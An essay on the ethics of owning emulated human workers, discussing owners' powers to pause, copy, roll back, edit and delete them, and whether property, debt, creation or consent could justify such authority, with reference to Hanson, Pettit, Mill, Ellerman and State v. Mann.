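# Consent, privacy and owner authority over emulated workers

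## Emulated workers and the powers of whoever runs them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for running a particular person's brain as software. Scientists would scan the brain in great detail, build a working model from the scan and run it on a computer, where it would think and behave as that person would. An emulation could hold a job. Because it would exist entirely on a computer, whoever controlled that computer could pause, copy, alter or erase the worker, and could watch everything it did, even outside working hours. No employer has ever had such powers over an employee, and it is far from obvious which of them anyone would be entitled to use.

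*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. So whoever holds an emulation of an accountant also holds what she remembers, including things she never wrote down or told anyone.

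With present methods, scanning at this level of detail would kill a living person, so it starts only after death. Researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image every section and trace the wiring with software and human proofreaders. They then fit a model to the wiring and to recordings of living neurons, and connect the model to a virtual or robotic body. The original, meaning the biological person whose brain was scanned, cannot be consulted afterwards.

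No human emulation exists, and the closest anyone has come to emulating a working animal is a fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms its head, turns towards a smell and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its brain model builds on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that very little of the 2024 model comes from measurement. The wiring map supplies which neurons touch and at how many points, but every neuron gets the same threshold and time constants. When Shiu's group tested the model's predictions on live flies, some held and some failed. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) says that nobody has uploaded a fly. The largest complete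 wiring map, described in MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* both put a human emulation a few decades away, but people who worked on the 2025 report are behind both pieces, so the two estimates are far from independent.

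### Hanson's labour market

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Hanson (2016), gives the most detailed picture of emulations at work. Hanson assumes that emulations, which he calls ems, have become cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies standard economics to this world.

Most of the scenario follows from how emulations are trained. A firm trains one emulation to do a job and then copies it, perhaps a million times, which spreads the cost of training over all the copies. Competition among copies pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day (a day as the emulation experiences it). They spend their leisure in very comfortable virtual surroundings.

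Spurs do most of the work. A spur is a copy that someone starts for one short task and then ends or retires. Many of the spur tasks Hanson describes last about an hour. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay to run them during time off. However, whatever a spur learns on the task is lost.

Emulations can also run at different speeds. Hanson's typical worker runs at a thousand times human speed, and he thinks the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. An hour of the worker's thought would therefore cost about the same at any speed in that range, so whoever pays for the hardware can set her speed to suit a deadline.

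A trained mind that anyone can copy is worth stealing. Most of Hanson's emulations fear mind theft, which for them is a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and the loss of whatever they invested in their own skills. (He thinks slavery possible in general, though at such low wages hardly profitable.)

Hanson's wage forecast assumes light regulation, and he allows that strong global coordination on copying could keep it from coming true. The powers of whoever runs a worker don't depend on that assumption, because they come from the worker being a file and a running program. They would also exist in a slow, rich and heavily regulated economy.

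### The owner's powers

A saved state is a stored record of an emulation at one moment. An instance is one running emulation, with its own experiences from the moment it starts. The owner here is whoever can do the things in the table, whether or not they have the right to, so a thief with a stolen saved state counts as an owner.

| Power | What the owner does | What it would mean for a human employee |
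|---|---|---|
| Start | Loads a saved state onto a machine and runs it | Waking on a day, and in a year, of the firm's choosing |
| Pause | Stops the computation, so that the instance notices only that the clocks have jumped | A general anaesthetic without notice, for as long as the firm likes |
| Speed up | Gives the instance more computing per second | At a thousand times human speed, nearly three years of work between one morning and the next |
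| Copy | Starts another instance from the same saved state | A newcomer at the next desk with her memories, her passwords and her view of whose husband he is |
| Roll back | Returns the emulation to an earlier saved state | Amnesia back to a moment that the firm picks |
| Edit | Changes the saved state before running it again | Drugs or brain surgery on the firm's orders |
| Delete | Erases the instance, its saved states or both | Dismissal and, if no saved state remains, death in the same act |
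| Record | Logs what goes into the instance, what comes out and what happens inside | Cameras in every room of her home, and a monitor on her brain |

Some of these powers are much more precise than the human comparison suggests. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive a copy at least every five subjective minutes. With copies that frequent, a rollback could erase a single conversation and keep the rest of the day.

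An owner who sets an emulated worker's speed also determines whom she can talk to. If she runs a thousand times faster than a biological human, a one-minute pause in a phone call with her sister lasts almost seventeen hours for her.

Editing is the weakest of the powers, at least at first, because changing a mind usefully requires understanding it, while copying it does not. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks, though he supposes a thousand useful ones in his wage estimate.

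Deletion covers very different acts. If an owner ends a spur (a short-lived copy) an hour after starting it and keeps the saved state, an hour of someone's experience is lost. Erasing every saved state as well leaves nobody who remembers being that person. Hanson predicts that emulations will think of an ended spur as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, and won't call it death. This is a forecast of their attitudes, and a competitive market would tend to favor workers whose attitudes suit their owners.

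Human employers also monitor staff, set hours and dismiss people, but their employees go home, and a friend or a labour inspector may notice if one stops turning up. Anywhere an instance could go is itself a program on some machine, and everything it sees and hears reaches it through that machine. Hanson's emulations agree to spend some time in test environments that they cannot tell from reality, which shows how fully an owner could control their surroundings. Outsiders would see even less. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated" inside a privately owned computer, and suggest that they may need something like child protection services.

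All of this describes power, the ability to make something happen. Having that ability does not by itself give anyone authority, the right to decide whether it happens.

### Four parties behind one word

Talk of "the owner" of an emulation tends to run together four parties with quite different claims. They could easily be four different firms.

The hardware owner runs the data centre. It can pause, slow down or switch off whatever is running there, and is best placed to record it. Hanson's emulations rent their hardware, so the hardware owner may be only the worker's landlord.

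Whoever holds a worker's saved state can start her on any suitable machine, copy her or restore her to an earlier state. If the holder falls out with one data centre, it only has to find another. The worker might share this role herself. Some of Hanson's emulations can veto new copies, and he expects those who can to feel a stronger ownership of their existence.

The employer sets the tasks and pays for them, but that role gives it no technical power over the worker. If an accountancy firm hires an emulation who rents her own machine and keeps her own saved state, the firm has about as much power over her as over a biological accountant it employs.

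The creditor lent the money for the worker's scan, training or first year of computing. Its claim takes effect only if she defaults, and its power over her then depends on what secured the loan. A creditor that can seize her saved state can start her up again, which is a much more serious power than a claim on her wages.

A worker who resigns needs only a new employer if different firms fill these roles. If a single company fills them all, she still owes for the scan and loses the machine she runs on, her home, her only backup and possibly her trade. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies may live off the intellectual property they embody, and that software piracy can amount to kidnapping when the software is a digital mind.

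Contracts alone would not keep the roles of landlord and owner separate. A data centre has to hold an instance in memory to run it, so unless a technical safeguard prevents it, a dishonest landlord can save its own copy of the instance's state and become a full owner without anyone's agreement.

### What sort of worker

We assume here that the emulated worker is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be, and they add a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. Under this principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience, who "differ only in the substrate of their implementation", have the same moral status, meaning that they matter equally for their own sakes. The main doubt is whether an emulation would have any experience. A computer might reproduce everything a brain does and feel nothing, much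 as a computer model of a storm gets nobody wet, a comparison made famous by the philosopher John Searle. Integrated information theory offers a different reason for doubt. It ties consciousness to the physical workings of the hardware rather than to the program, and on this view an ordinary computer would have next to none.

Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively and say they are not ready to endorse them officially. They also list possible exceptions to the principle. Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and human babies. Shelly Kagan holds that having come close to developing typical human faculties can also raise it. Both accounts give some beings a higher status than their own capacities would, but neither lowers the status of a worker with the full capacities of an adult. Equal status would still allow different rules.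 For example, minds that anyone can copy quickly may well need laws on reproduction that biological people don't.

The emulated worker is assumed to be conscious because otherwise it could not be wronged. If it were not conscious, the company would own a very good accounting program, and the privacy at stake would be that of the original person and her family, since the program's memory contains details of their lives.

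Assume also that the original was an adult with ordinary abilities when scanned. An instance started this morning remembers a childhood, a professional training and many years of doing other people's tax returns, even though a law that counted age from the start of the run would treat it as a newborn. It is competent, meaning that it can understand a particular decision, weigh it and express a choice. The assumption fits Hanson's forecast reasonably well, since he expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and children among emulations to be rare. It leaves out minds that grow up in software and workers whom an owner has edited until they can no longer make decisions. Someone might have to decide for them, as a parent or guardian does. A competent adult needs no guardian, so an owner who claims the right to decide for her has to justify that claim on other grounds.

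Mara, a hypothetical emulated accountant, remembers her original's career as a bookkeeper. She works ten subjective hours a day, two fewer than Hanson would predict, and spends the rest in a virtual flat, where she sleeps, cooks, rings her friends and talks to herself. Her employer paid for the scan, holds her saved state and owns the servers that run both her office and her flat. The software that logs what she does to a ledger can also log what she does in the bath, so her employer can see everything she does, even though she is good at her job and nobody suspects her of anything.

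## Where an owner's authority could come from and where it ends

Suppose Mara tells her employer that it has no right to pause her over the weekend. The company's lawyer could answer in four lines:

1. The company owns the computer.
2. Mara is a process running on that computer.
3. Owners may do as they like with their property.
4. So the company may do as it likes with Mara.

The first two lines are true in Mara's case. The third is too broad even for hammers, since a man may not use his own hammer to hit his neighbour or, in most countries, his own dog. The lawyer can repair it by adding "so long as they harm nobody else", but the argument then works only if Mara is property and not somebody else, which is the point in dispute.

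An emulated worker depends completely on the company's property, which gives some support to the company's claim to authority over her. But people often depend on property that belongs to others, and the owner's authority over them is still limited. Passengers can't leave a shipping line's ship in mid-ocean. The captain may send them to their cabins in a storm or lock up a man who attacks the crew, because somebody has to bring the ship in safely, but he may not sell them or throw them overboard when their fare runs out. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, thinks air passengers' dependence is unobjectionable partly because they chose it, and an emulation never chose to be started. But a castaway rescued by the crew hasn't agreed to anything either, and the captain has no more right to drown him than to drown a passenger with a ticket.

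A landlord can charge rent, enter to make repairs and, with notice, take the flat back, but ownership gives him no say in whom the tenant marries. The company has a similar claim to take back its server, but moving out is harder for Mara than for a tenant. She needs another machine and her saved state, and without them eviction kills her. So the company has to wait until she can move before it reclaims the server.

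The closest case is a hospital that owns a patient's ventilator. Doctors may stop ventilation when it no longer helps, and in a shortage they may have to choose who gets a machine. But the hospital can't make the patient work for it, and it can't turn down her oxygen when she is rude.

The lawyer may object that a patient exists apart from her ventilator, while Mara is only what the machine is doing. That is true, but it makes the machine seem more like her body than her lodgings. Anders Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, proposes that emulated persons should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". Mara may not need ownership, since an emulation can change machines overnight. A right to some suitable machine, and to take her saved state there, would protect her nearly as well.

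Running the saved state from a scan starts a person. The company's lawyer could also argue that the company paid for the scan, so it owns the saved state and may copy and run it like any other file. But paying for the scan doesn't establish that the company may start people and put them to work.

### Making her, paying for her, hiring her

The company might say instead that Mara owes it her existence. Parents can say the same of their children, and they do decide where a child lives and goes to school. But their authority rests on the child's inability to run her own life, and it ends when she grows up. Mara grew up decades before she was scanned, so the company can't claim a parent's authority over her.

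Creating a being gives its creator duties toward it. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a blog essay about AI systems that matter morally for their own sake, compares their developers to parents, who must meet a child's basic needs as well as refrain from harming her. It adds that the law would have to enforce such duties, since developers have no biological attachment to what they make. John Stuart Mill made a related complaint about fathers in *Applications*, the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people behaved as if a man's children were literally part of him, when the state should closely watch any power it lets one person hold over another.

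Debt for running costs is an old justification for mastery. Ellerman (2024), in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, who argued that a child born to an enslaved mother could not leave without the master's consent. Pufendorf reasoned that the child ate the master's food for years before he could do any useful work, and that a lifetime of service would hardly be worth more than his keep. The company could make the same argument about Mara, with electricity in place of food. In both cases the creditor chose to incur the cost, and the debtor could not refuse.

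The creditor may also control how fast she can repay. Say Mara earns 100 a day, her hardware costs 98 and she owes 10,000 for the scan. Interest at 7.3 per cent a year comes to 2 a day. That is all she has left, so she never repays any of the principal. Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware, and the closer they get, the longer such debts last.

An ordinary creditor is owed money but has no claim on the debtor herself. In 1867 the United States outlawed peonage, forced labour to pay off a debt, and Ellerman notes that the ban covered voluntary as well as involuntary servitude. The economist Frank Knight considered this sort of protection a disadvantage to workers. Courts won't enforce a promise of future labour, so a worker can't raise money against her own earning power. This would especially affect an emulation, whose saved state may be the only valuable thing she can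 pledge. But seizing it would also give the lender her labour, so a ban on peonage would have to rule it out as security.

An employment contract lets an employer choose a worker's tasks during agreed hours, and the worker can end it by resigning. Whether the employer may also control her life outside work is a separate dispute. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone saw no difference in kind between a seven-year apprenticeship and service for life. Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom Mill cites in *Applications*, thought that promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time. A law setting such a limit for emulations would have to specify whether it is measured in calendar time or in the worker's own time, because one calendar year would be a thousand years for a worker running at a thousand times human speed.

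Guardianship would give the company far more authority, including over where she lives and what treatment she has, but only if she were unable to make those decisions herself. Mill's example in *On Liberty* is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. If the bridge is merely risky, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect. Mara is able to reflect. A guardian also has to act for the ward's good, and the company is poorly suited to that because it makes money by selling her bookkeeping.

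Aristotle's theory of natural slavery is an old warning about such claims. As the classicist Josiah Ober described it in a 2021 talk, the theory held that some people are slaves by nature because they can't reason with others towards common interests, and so do best under a master. Aristotle admitted that nature had given these people no visible mark. Ober thinks Aristotle invented them because his ideal city needed a great deal of menial labour and he did not want to believe that such labour ruined anyone capable of a full life. An owner who could edit Mara could actually make her incompetent and then apply to be her guardian, so a decent law would bar anyone who profits from a worker's labour from becoming its guardian.

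Public safety is the only ground for authority over a competent adult who has signed nothing and owes nothing. The usual model is quarantine. A health authority may confine a healthy traveller who has met an infectious disease, but it needs evidence of exposure, the confinement lasts only as long as the risk, and in a well-run system the traveller can appeal. An emulation might carry malicious code that could spread to other workers. Pausing her would be a mild form of quarantine because she would not feel the time pass, though she could still miss important events, such as her sister's wedding. In an emergency, a data centre's operator might have to act first and justify the decision afterwards, as a ship's captain does. The authority would still belong to a public body, and a company could not use it to pause her because business was slow. It is harder to say how much monitoring public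 safety could justify.

One company could hold several of these titles at once, as Mara's does. It could then set her tasks, bill her for electricity and ask for its server back. Combining the titles does not allow the company to rewrite her memories or restart her after she resigns, because no single title allows either.

### Why a kind owner is not enough

Philip Pettit, who defends the Roman republican idea of freedom, thinks that Mara would be unfree even if the company were run by decent people who would never use most of its powers. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening any of these. Someone dominates her in a choice if he has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if he never uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer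 who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her say what she likes. The employer dominates her because she speaks by his permission, which he could withdraw.

An owner can easily interfere in all the ways Pettit describes. He can pause Mara before she makes a phone call, or run her in a copy of her flat where the call reaches an actor. Ober, who accepts much of Pettit's view, adds that people in this position hold themselves back in advance and keep watching for interference that may never come.

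Pettit cares most about protecting the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others and moving house, and does not ask for protection against every slight. His rough test for whether people are secure enough in these liberties is whether they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on others' power to interfere. Social pressure can sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful, so the protection need not all come from the law. A worker can also fail the test without knowing it. If the company could have deleted Mara at any time during a happy decade, she was dominated for all ten years, even if she learns of it only afterwards.

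Pettit's definition of domination helps her less than it might, because it requires the dominating party to know of its power. If a hosting firm had no idea that one of its programs was a conscious accountant, it would not dominate her by this definition, even though it could switch her off tomorrow and she would be in as much danger as if it knew.

Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks the deeper complaint is about one person being made inferior to another. As Pettit reads him, this inferiority requires a real relationship between individuals in which somebody registers the difference in power, and the stronger party may be able to undo it by declining to use or endorse that power. A modest, respectful owner might then cure the wrong. Mara could reasonably prefer Pettit's account, because her owner's respect would not stop the owner's successor from deleting her.

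Chomanski offers the best case for the kind owner. In his thought experiment, a genie offers a man, Balthasar, the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The child will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it at any point in its life. Everyone in Balthasar's world can always be relied on to do what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks it is clearly permissible for him to accept. In a second version, where people are cruel and selfish, Chomanski thinks accepting is clearly wrong. In the real world, he says, the answer depends on what we can expect others to do with the power.

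The first case is persuasive because the story guarantees that Balthasar is good, and no actual owner comes with that guarantee. The decent people who run Mara's company may retire, go bankrupt or sell to somebody worse, and control of the device would then pass to someone else. If the present managers want to do more than promise, they can lodge her saved state with an independent trustee and give up the ability to delete it on their own. This would reduce the power over her that Pettit objects to.

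### State v. Mann

In 1829 the Supreme Court of North Carolina took the opposite view, that a master's power has to be absolute. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner. Murray recounts in *State v. Mann* that he whipped her for a trifling offence and, when she ran, shot her and wounded her gravely. A jury convicted him of assault and battery, but the court overturned the conviction. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote in its opinion that the "power of the master must be absolute" if the slave's submission is to be perfect.

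Mann did not own Lydia, but Ruffin held that whoever hires a slave counts as the owner for the time being, because hirer and owner have the same purpose, to get the work done. According to ANCHOR, a North Carolina history resource, Virginia judges had already declined to come between owners and the people they enslaved, for fear of weakening slavery, and Ruffin extended the same immunity to a poor man whom most planters would not have thought fit for it. Under a rule like his, a firm that rented Mara for a week would have every power over her that her owner has.

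The state's Attorney-General had compared slave owners to parents, tutors and masters of apprentices, whose authority the courts did limit. Ruffin replied that those relations exist for the young person's good, while slavery exists for the master's profit. He argued that nobody can be reasoned into working all his life for another man's benefit, so only unchecked force can make him do it, and the slave has to know that "there is no appeal from his master". Ruffin conceded that anyone who judged this as a matter of moral right would have to reject it.

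So the opinion shows only that slavery needs absolute power, and a reader may take that as a reason to give up slavery, as many did. The opinion had more success with abolitionists than in the South, according to *Greene on New Evidence on Old Case* (2009), and Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote about it with a sort of horrified admiration. Ruffin was hardly neutral. The Advisory Commission on Portraits' *Report and Recommendation to the Supreme Court of North Carolina* (2020) mentions his active part in the slave business.

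He thought enslaved people had some protection from a few statutes, the master's financial interest, affection between people who had grown up together, and the disapproval of neighbours. None of this had kept Mann from shooting Lydia. Mann had only hired her, so he had less to lose than her owner. An owner of emulations might have even less to lose. A planter who crippled a worker had destroyed something he had paid for, but the company can work one instance of Mara until she breaks down, then start another from Monday's saved state.

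### Could she sign it all away?

Mara might agree to give the company absolute power over her. Suppose her sister is dying, and the company will pay for an expensive scan if Mara permanently signs over all her rights. She is competent, nobody has lied to her, and she thinks it is a good bargain.

Under Robert Nozick's libertarian philosophy, she could sign. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." If her life belongs to her, anyone who forbids the sale is claiming to run her life better than she can. The economist Walter Block, whom Ellerman also quotes, holds that the only thing wrong with historical slavery was that the slaves had not agreed to it. Ellerman reports that Nozick later accepted that some rights should be inalienable, meaning that nobody can give them up, even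 by consent.

Locke argued that a man has no right to kill himself, so he can't give a master the right to kill him, though he may sell himself into what Locke called drudgery. If Locke is right, the company can't buy the right to delete Mara, but his argument depends on a view of suicide that many people no longer share.

Mill's objection in *Applications* doesn't need that premise. We leave people to their own choices because we value their liberty, and because what someone freely chooses is probably at least bearable to her. If she sells herself, she gives up that liberty in a single act. She can no longer leave, so she can't show that she still finds the arrangement bearable. Mill concludes that freedom can't include being "free not to be free". He accepts that life constantly requires us to give up some freedom, but he thinks that almost no promise, apart from those about money, should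 be impossible to back out of. The sister's scan is a hard case for him, because Mara wants the money for something she values more than her own later freedom. Mill could answer that she may work for it, even for many years, as long as she can still stop.

Ellerman argues that consent can't make a slavery contract valid, because a person can't hand over her capacity to decide. I can lend you my van and have nothing more to do with it, but if I promise to obey your every word, I am still the one who obeys. Courts recognise this when an employee helps to commit a crime, and they don't let him plead that he was only a tool. A slavery contract gives someone the legal status of a thing while she remains, in fact, a responsible person, and Ellerman holds that this mismatch makes it void. In his comic example, a libertarian envies his rich neighbour's dogs and signs a contract to become one. If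 the neighbour then tired of him and had him put down, everyone would call it murder despite the contract.

Older versions of the argument for inalienable rights assumed that a master could not get at the mind directly. Seneca wrote that slavery holds the body and leaves the mind free, Luther said that rulers can't force belief, and Spinoza said that no one's mind can lie wholly at another's disposal. The owner of an emulation's saved state, however, can edit her mind. If she still weighs things up and decides after his edits, Ellerman's point survives, because she is a responsible person whatever the file's licence says. If the edits leave nobody who decides, the owner has destroyed her agency rather than acquired it. In between are minds that he has adjusted so that they reliably decide his way, or that he designed from the start to want to serve. A defender of inalienable rights can no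 longer safely claim that it is impossible to take away these minds' freedom to decide, and has to argue instead that doing so is wrong.

Another worry is that the argument also rules out ordinary employment. Ellerman accepts this in *Inalienable Rights*, where he regards employment as renting a person, but most readers will not. An employee who takes instructions from nine to five remains a legal person all day, can sue her employer and can quit, so the mismatch is much harder to find. By the same reasoning, Ellerman's argument might not rule out a contract for lifelong service that left Mara her legal personality, though Mill's requirement that she be able to leave would still rule it out.

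### Would owners want slaves?

People have enslaved others without any right to do so, and economists disagree about whether owners of emulations would benefit from enslaving them. In 2016 Bryan Caplan predicted that most of Hanson's ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He first argues that human feelings evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, so most people would not see emulations as human and the law would not protect them. In a follow-up on Econlib, he expects people to treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game.

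Humans would also decide at the start whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies would wake up in. If neither law nor conscience stopped them, they would choose whatever was most profitable. According to Caplan, a selfish owner's only reason not to treat a worker as a slave is that he doesn't know how much she can do. If he can't tell whether a slow worker is idle or exhausted, it may be profitable to offer her rewards. Copying lets him find out, by starting a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel. He can then demand the best result from every later copy under threat of torture.

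Caplan would pick docile people to copy, because frightening a defiant worker into obedience costs money. Slaveholders faced the same problem and sent rebellious people to professional "breakers". He sees nothing that would later weaken the owners' control, since treating emulations kindly would cost more in total as their population grew, and docile workers don't organise revolts. This doesn't distress him, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

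In his blog post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights that an owner can combine in several ways. Full control, with pain as the main incentive, suited galleys, mines and cotton fields, where an overseer could see who was slacking. Slaves with more complex jobs usually kept some discretion and some of the income, and a few bought their freedom. An owner could also let a worker choose her own job and home while she paid off a loan, or sell the rights back to her and her friends for a ransom.

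Most emulations would do complex work, where frightened workers can do a great deal of damage and motivation makes a worker much more valuable. Owners could therefore get nearly everything they wanted without slavery. As Hanson puts it, "Debt should be good enough." The first emulations would be well-paid volunteers from a society that forbids slavery, and one who ran short of money could run more slowly instead of selling herself into slavery. Hanson also finds little sign that employers want docility. It goes along with neuroticism, and neurotic workers tend to be less productive. He concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill a whole sector.

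In a comment under Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey disputes the step in Caplan's argument about information. A human owner who checks on his fast workers once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their time. He could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but somebody would have to watch them too.

Caplan's test with copies is convincing for a task that many copies can do side by side, because the owner can compare their results. The owner learns much less from it about a manager who has to decide what the task is. Hanson forecasts that spurs will do most of the work, which is awkward for his own position because their short tasks are the kind that an owner could most easily compare.

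Debt is not obviously a mild alternative. Hanson estimates that about 0.3 per cent of the world's population is enslaved today, mostly through debt bondage. If he is right about complex jobs, the workers are treated better because cruelty is unprofitable. Cruelty could become profitable if the work changed, and on Pettit's view the workers would have been unfree even while they were treated well.

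### One protector or several

If profit and kindness are both unreliable, somebody has to restrain the owner. Roman republicans knew that a state with this power could be dangerous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they distinguished *dominium*, domination by a private party, from *imperium*, domination by the state.

Chomanski takes the second danger very seriously. He borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. A person is vulnerable to someone if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. She is less vulnerable if more independent suppliers can provide the thing, if she needs it less, or if the supplier has less discretion to withhold it. Emulations are highly vulnerable by all three measures. They have adult minds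 but are as dependent as small children, perhaps for their whole existence.

Chomanski doubts all the obvious remedies because they put a public body in charge, and ordinary, self-interested people would staff it. If the state licensed the makers of emulations, interest groups would try to capture the licensing. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Nobody has a workable measure of how well ethics boards protect research subjects. Someone would have to enforce even Sandberg's plan to give emulations their own hardware. Republican theorists would let citizens contest what officials do, but Chomanski suspects that voters who know little about policy in general won't study the rules for emulations.

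He would let emulations buy protection from competing agencies. Because emulations earn money and want to be safe, agencies would have reason to serve them well and to look for mistreated emulations, who would be potential customers. An agency might find a secret laboratory by its electricity use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. A worker who disliked her protector could switch to another, so no single protector would have complete power over her. He calls these proposals schematic.

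They would work best for workers who are already fairly free. Mara can hire an agency only if she has her own money and her employer lets the call go through. An enslaved spur with an hour to live has neither the money nor the time. Owners can shop around too, and they have more to spend. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries with lenient rules, and a country could attract data centres in the same way. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that competition tends to weaken protection that costs money, and that buyers and sellers can both gain from a trade that harms a digital mind with no say in it.

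The two approaches could be combined under Chomanski's graded definition. Competing hosts and agencies reduce a worker's dependence only if she can reach them, so the law would have to guarantee that she can leave with her saved state and can always contact someone outside. For emulated animals, which can't hire anyone, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could cover a worker whose owner has cut her off. Somebody would still need the power to enter the data centre and make the company hand over the worker's file. A private agency with that power over every data centre in the country would be hard to distinguish from a government, and its customers would need some way to contest its actions.

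## Consent to being copied, run and put to work

Even if a worker can't validly sell herself into slavery, she can still agree to a great deal, and employers and surgeons depend on such agreements every day. If Mara agreed to a week's work on a client's accounts, the company would have a far better claim to her labour than owning the server gives it. It would also need someone's agreement to copy her and to start her, which is harder to obtain.

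Doctors and lawyers generally require four things for consent to be valid. The person must be competent, understand what she is agreeing to, be free from force and deception, and be able to change her mind. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, covers all four. Under its ninth article, the subject of an experiment may stop it when she can't bear to go on.

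### Waking up at work

Suppose the company starts Mara for the first time at nine on a Monday, at her desk, with a client's ledger open in front of her. The last thing she remembers is a hospital ward. Nobody could have asked her permission to start her, because there was no one to ask until she was running, so her own consent can cover only what happens after nine o'clock.

Mara, an emulated worker, is assumed to be competent, but the company chose the state she woke up in. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company whose emulation does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap after a good holiday. A worker in that mood may also agree to more. Being cheerful doesn't make Mara incompetent, so the company can choose that mood without breaking any rule about competence. But the choice gives the company an influence over her answer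 that she can't detect, so she could reasonably insist that it ask any important question again when she is having a bad day.

Unlike a human job applicant, Mara has to be told what year it is. She also needs to know how fast she is running, who holds her saved states, how many other instances of her are at work and what will happen to her when she finishes the ledger. If she is a spur but expects to go home tonight, she hasn't agreed to end at ten o'clock. She can't check any of the company's answers from inside its machine, so she needs a way to contact somebody outside it.

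The company tells Mara that it will pause her indefinitely if she would rather not work. A common test for telling a legitimate offer, such as an employer's "no work, no pay", from a threat, such as a robber's "your money or your life", is whether refusing would leave the person worse off than she has a right to be. By that test, the company is threatening Mara if she has a right to move to another machine with her saved state. If the company will instead send her file wherever she likes, she loses only her job by refusing.

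An owner can also get consent without threats, by asking repeatedly. Suppose Mara has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to work through the weekend, however the company words the request. If she refuses, the company restores her saved state and asks again in different words. She remembers none of her refusals. After a hundred tries, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, and on average the company needs twenty. It then keeps the instance who agreed, along with a recording of a competent, informed worker agreeing under no pressure. The method works only on people who might be persuaded, since someone who objects on principle will refuse every time. Mara's agreement is worth very little unless the company also discloses how often it asked.

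The right to withdraw creates a problem for anyone who employs spurs. A spur who agreed at 9:00 to end at 10:00 may change her mind at 9:55. If the company erases her anyway, it destroys someone who is asking it not to, and her earlier agreement does little to justify that. The company doesn't have to keep paying to run her, though. It can pause her and store her state, provided that somebody has a duty to restart her one day.

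### Whether the original's signature binds her

Suppose that, before she died, Mara's original signed a form agreeing that any emulation of her would work for the company. The company could treat this as a promise. Bostrom and Shulman think a person can survive as an emulation, much as she might survive a coma, and a patient who wakes from a coma still owes what she owed before. But an emulation, unlike a coma patient, can be copied. If the original promised a year of bookkeeping in return for the scan and the company starts ten instances, it could demand a year from each and get ten years' work, though it was promised only one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances may share responsibilities, in which case the ten could owe a year between them, or about five weeks each.

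Even if there is only one Mara, she keeps her original's right to resign if she is the same person, though she may then owe compensation. If she is a different person, she never promised anything. The company could keep her in the job only by treating her as the same person when it cites the form and as a different person when she resigns.

An advance directive looks like a better model. In it, a competent adult sets out what treatment she wants or refuses in case she later can't decide for herself. Doctors follow it because she can't choose, and if she recovers that ability they ask her instead. Mara can answer questions from the moment she starts. So her original's directive has authority over whether anyone may start her, since no one else could have had a say, but not over whether she does the ledger. The directive should have most force as a refusal. If the original wrote that nobody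 was ever to run her, the company can't defend itself by saying that the instance it started seems happy enough.

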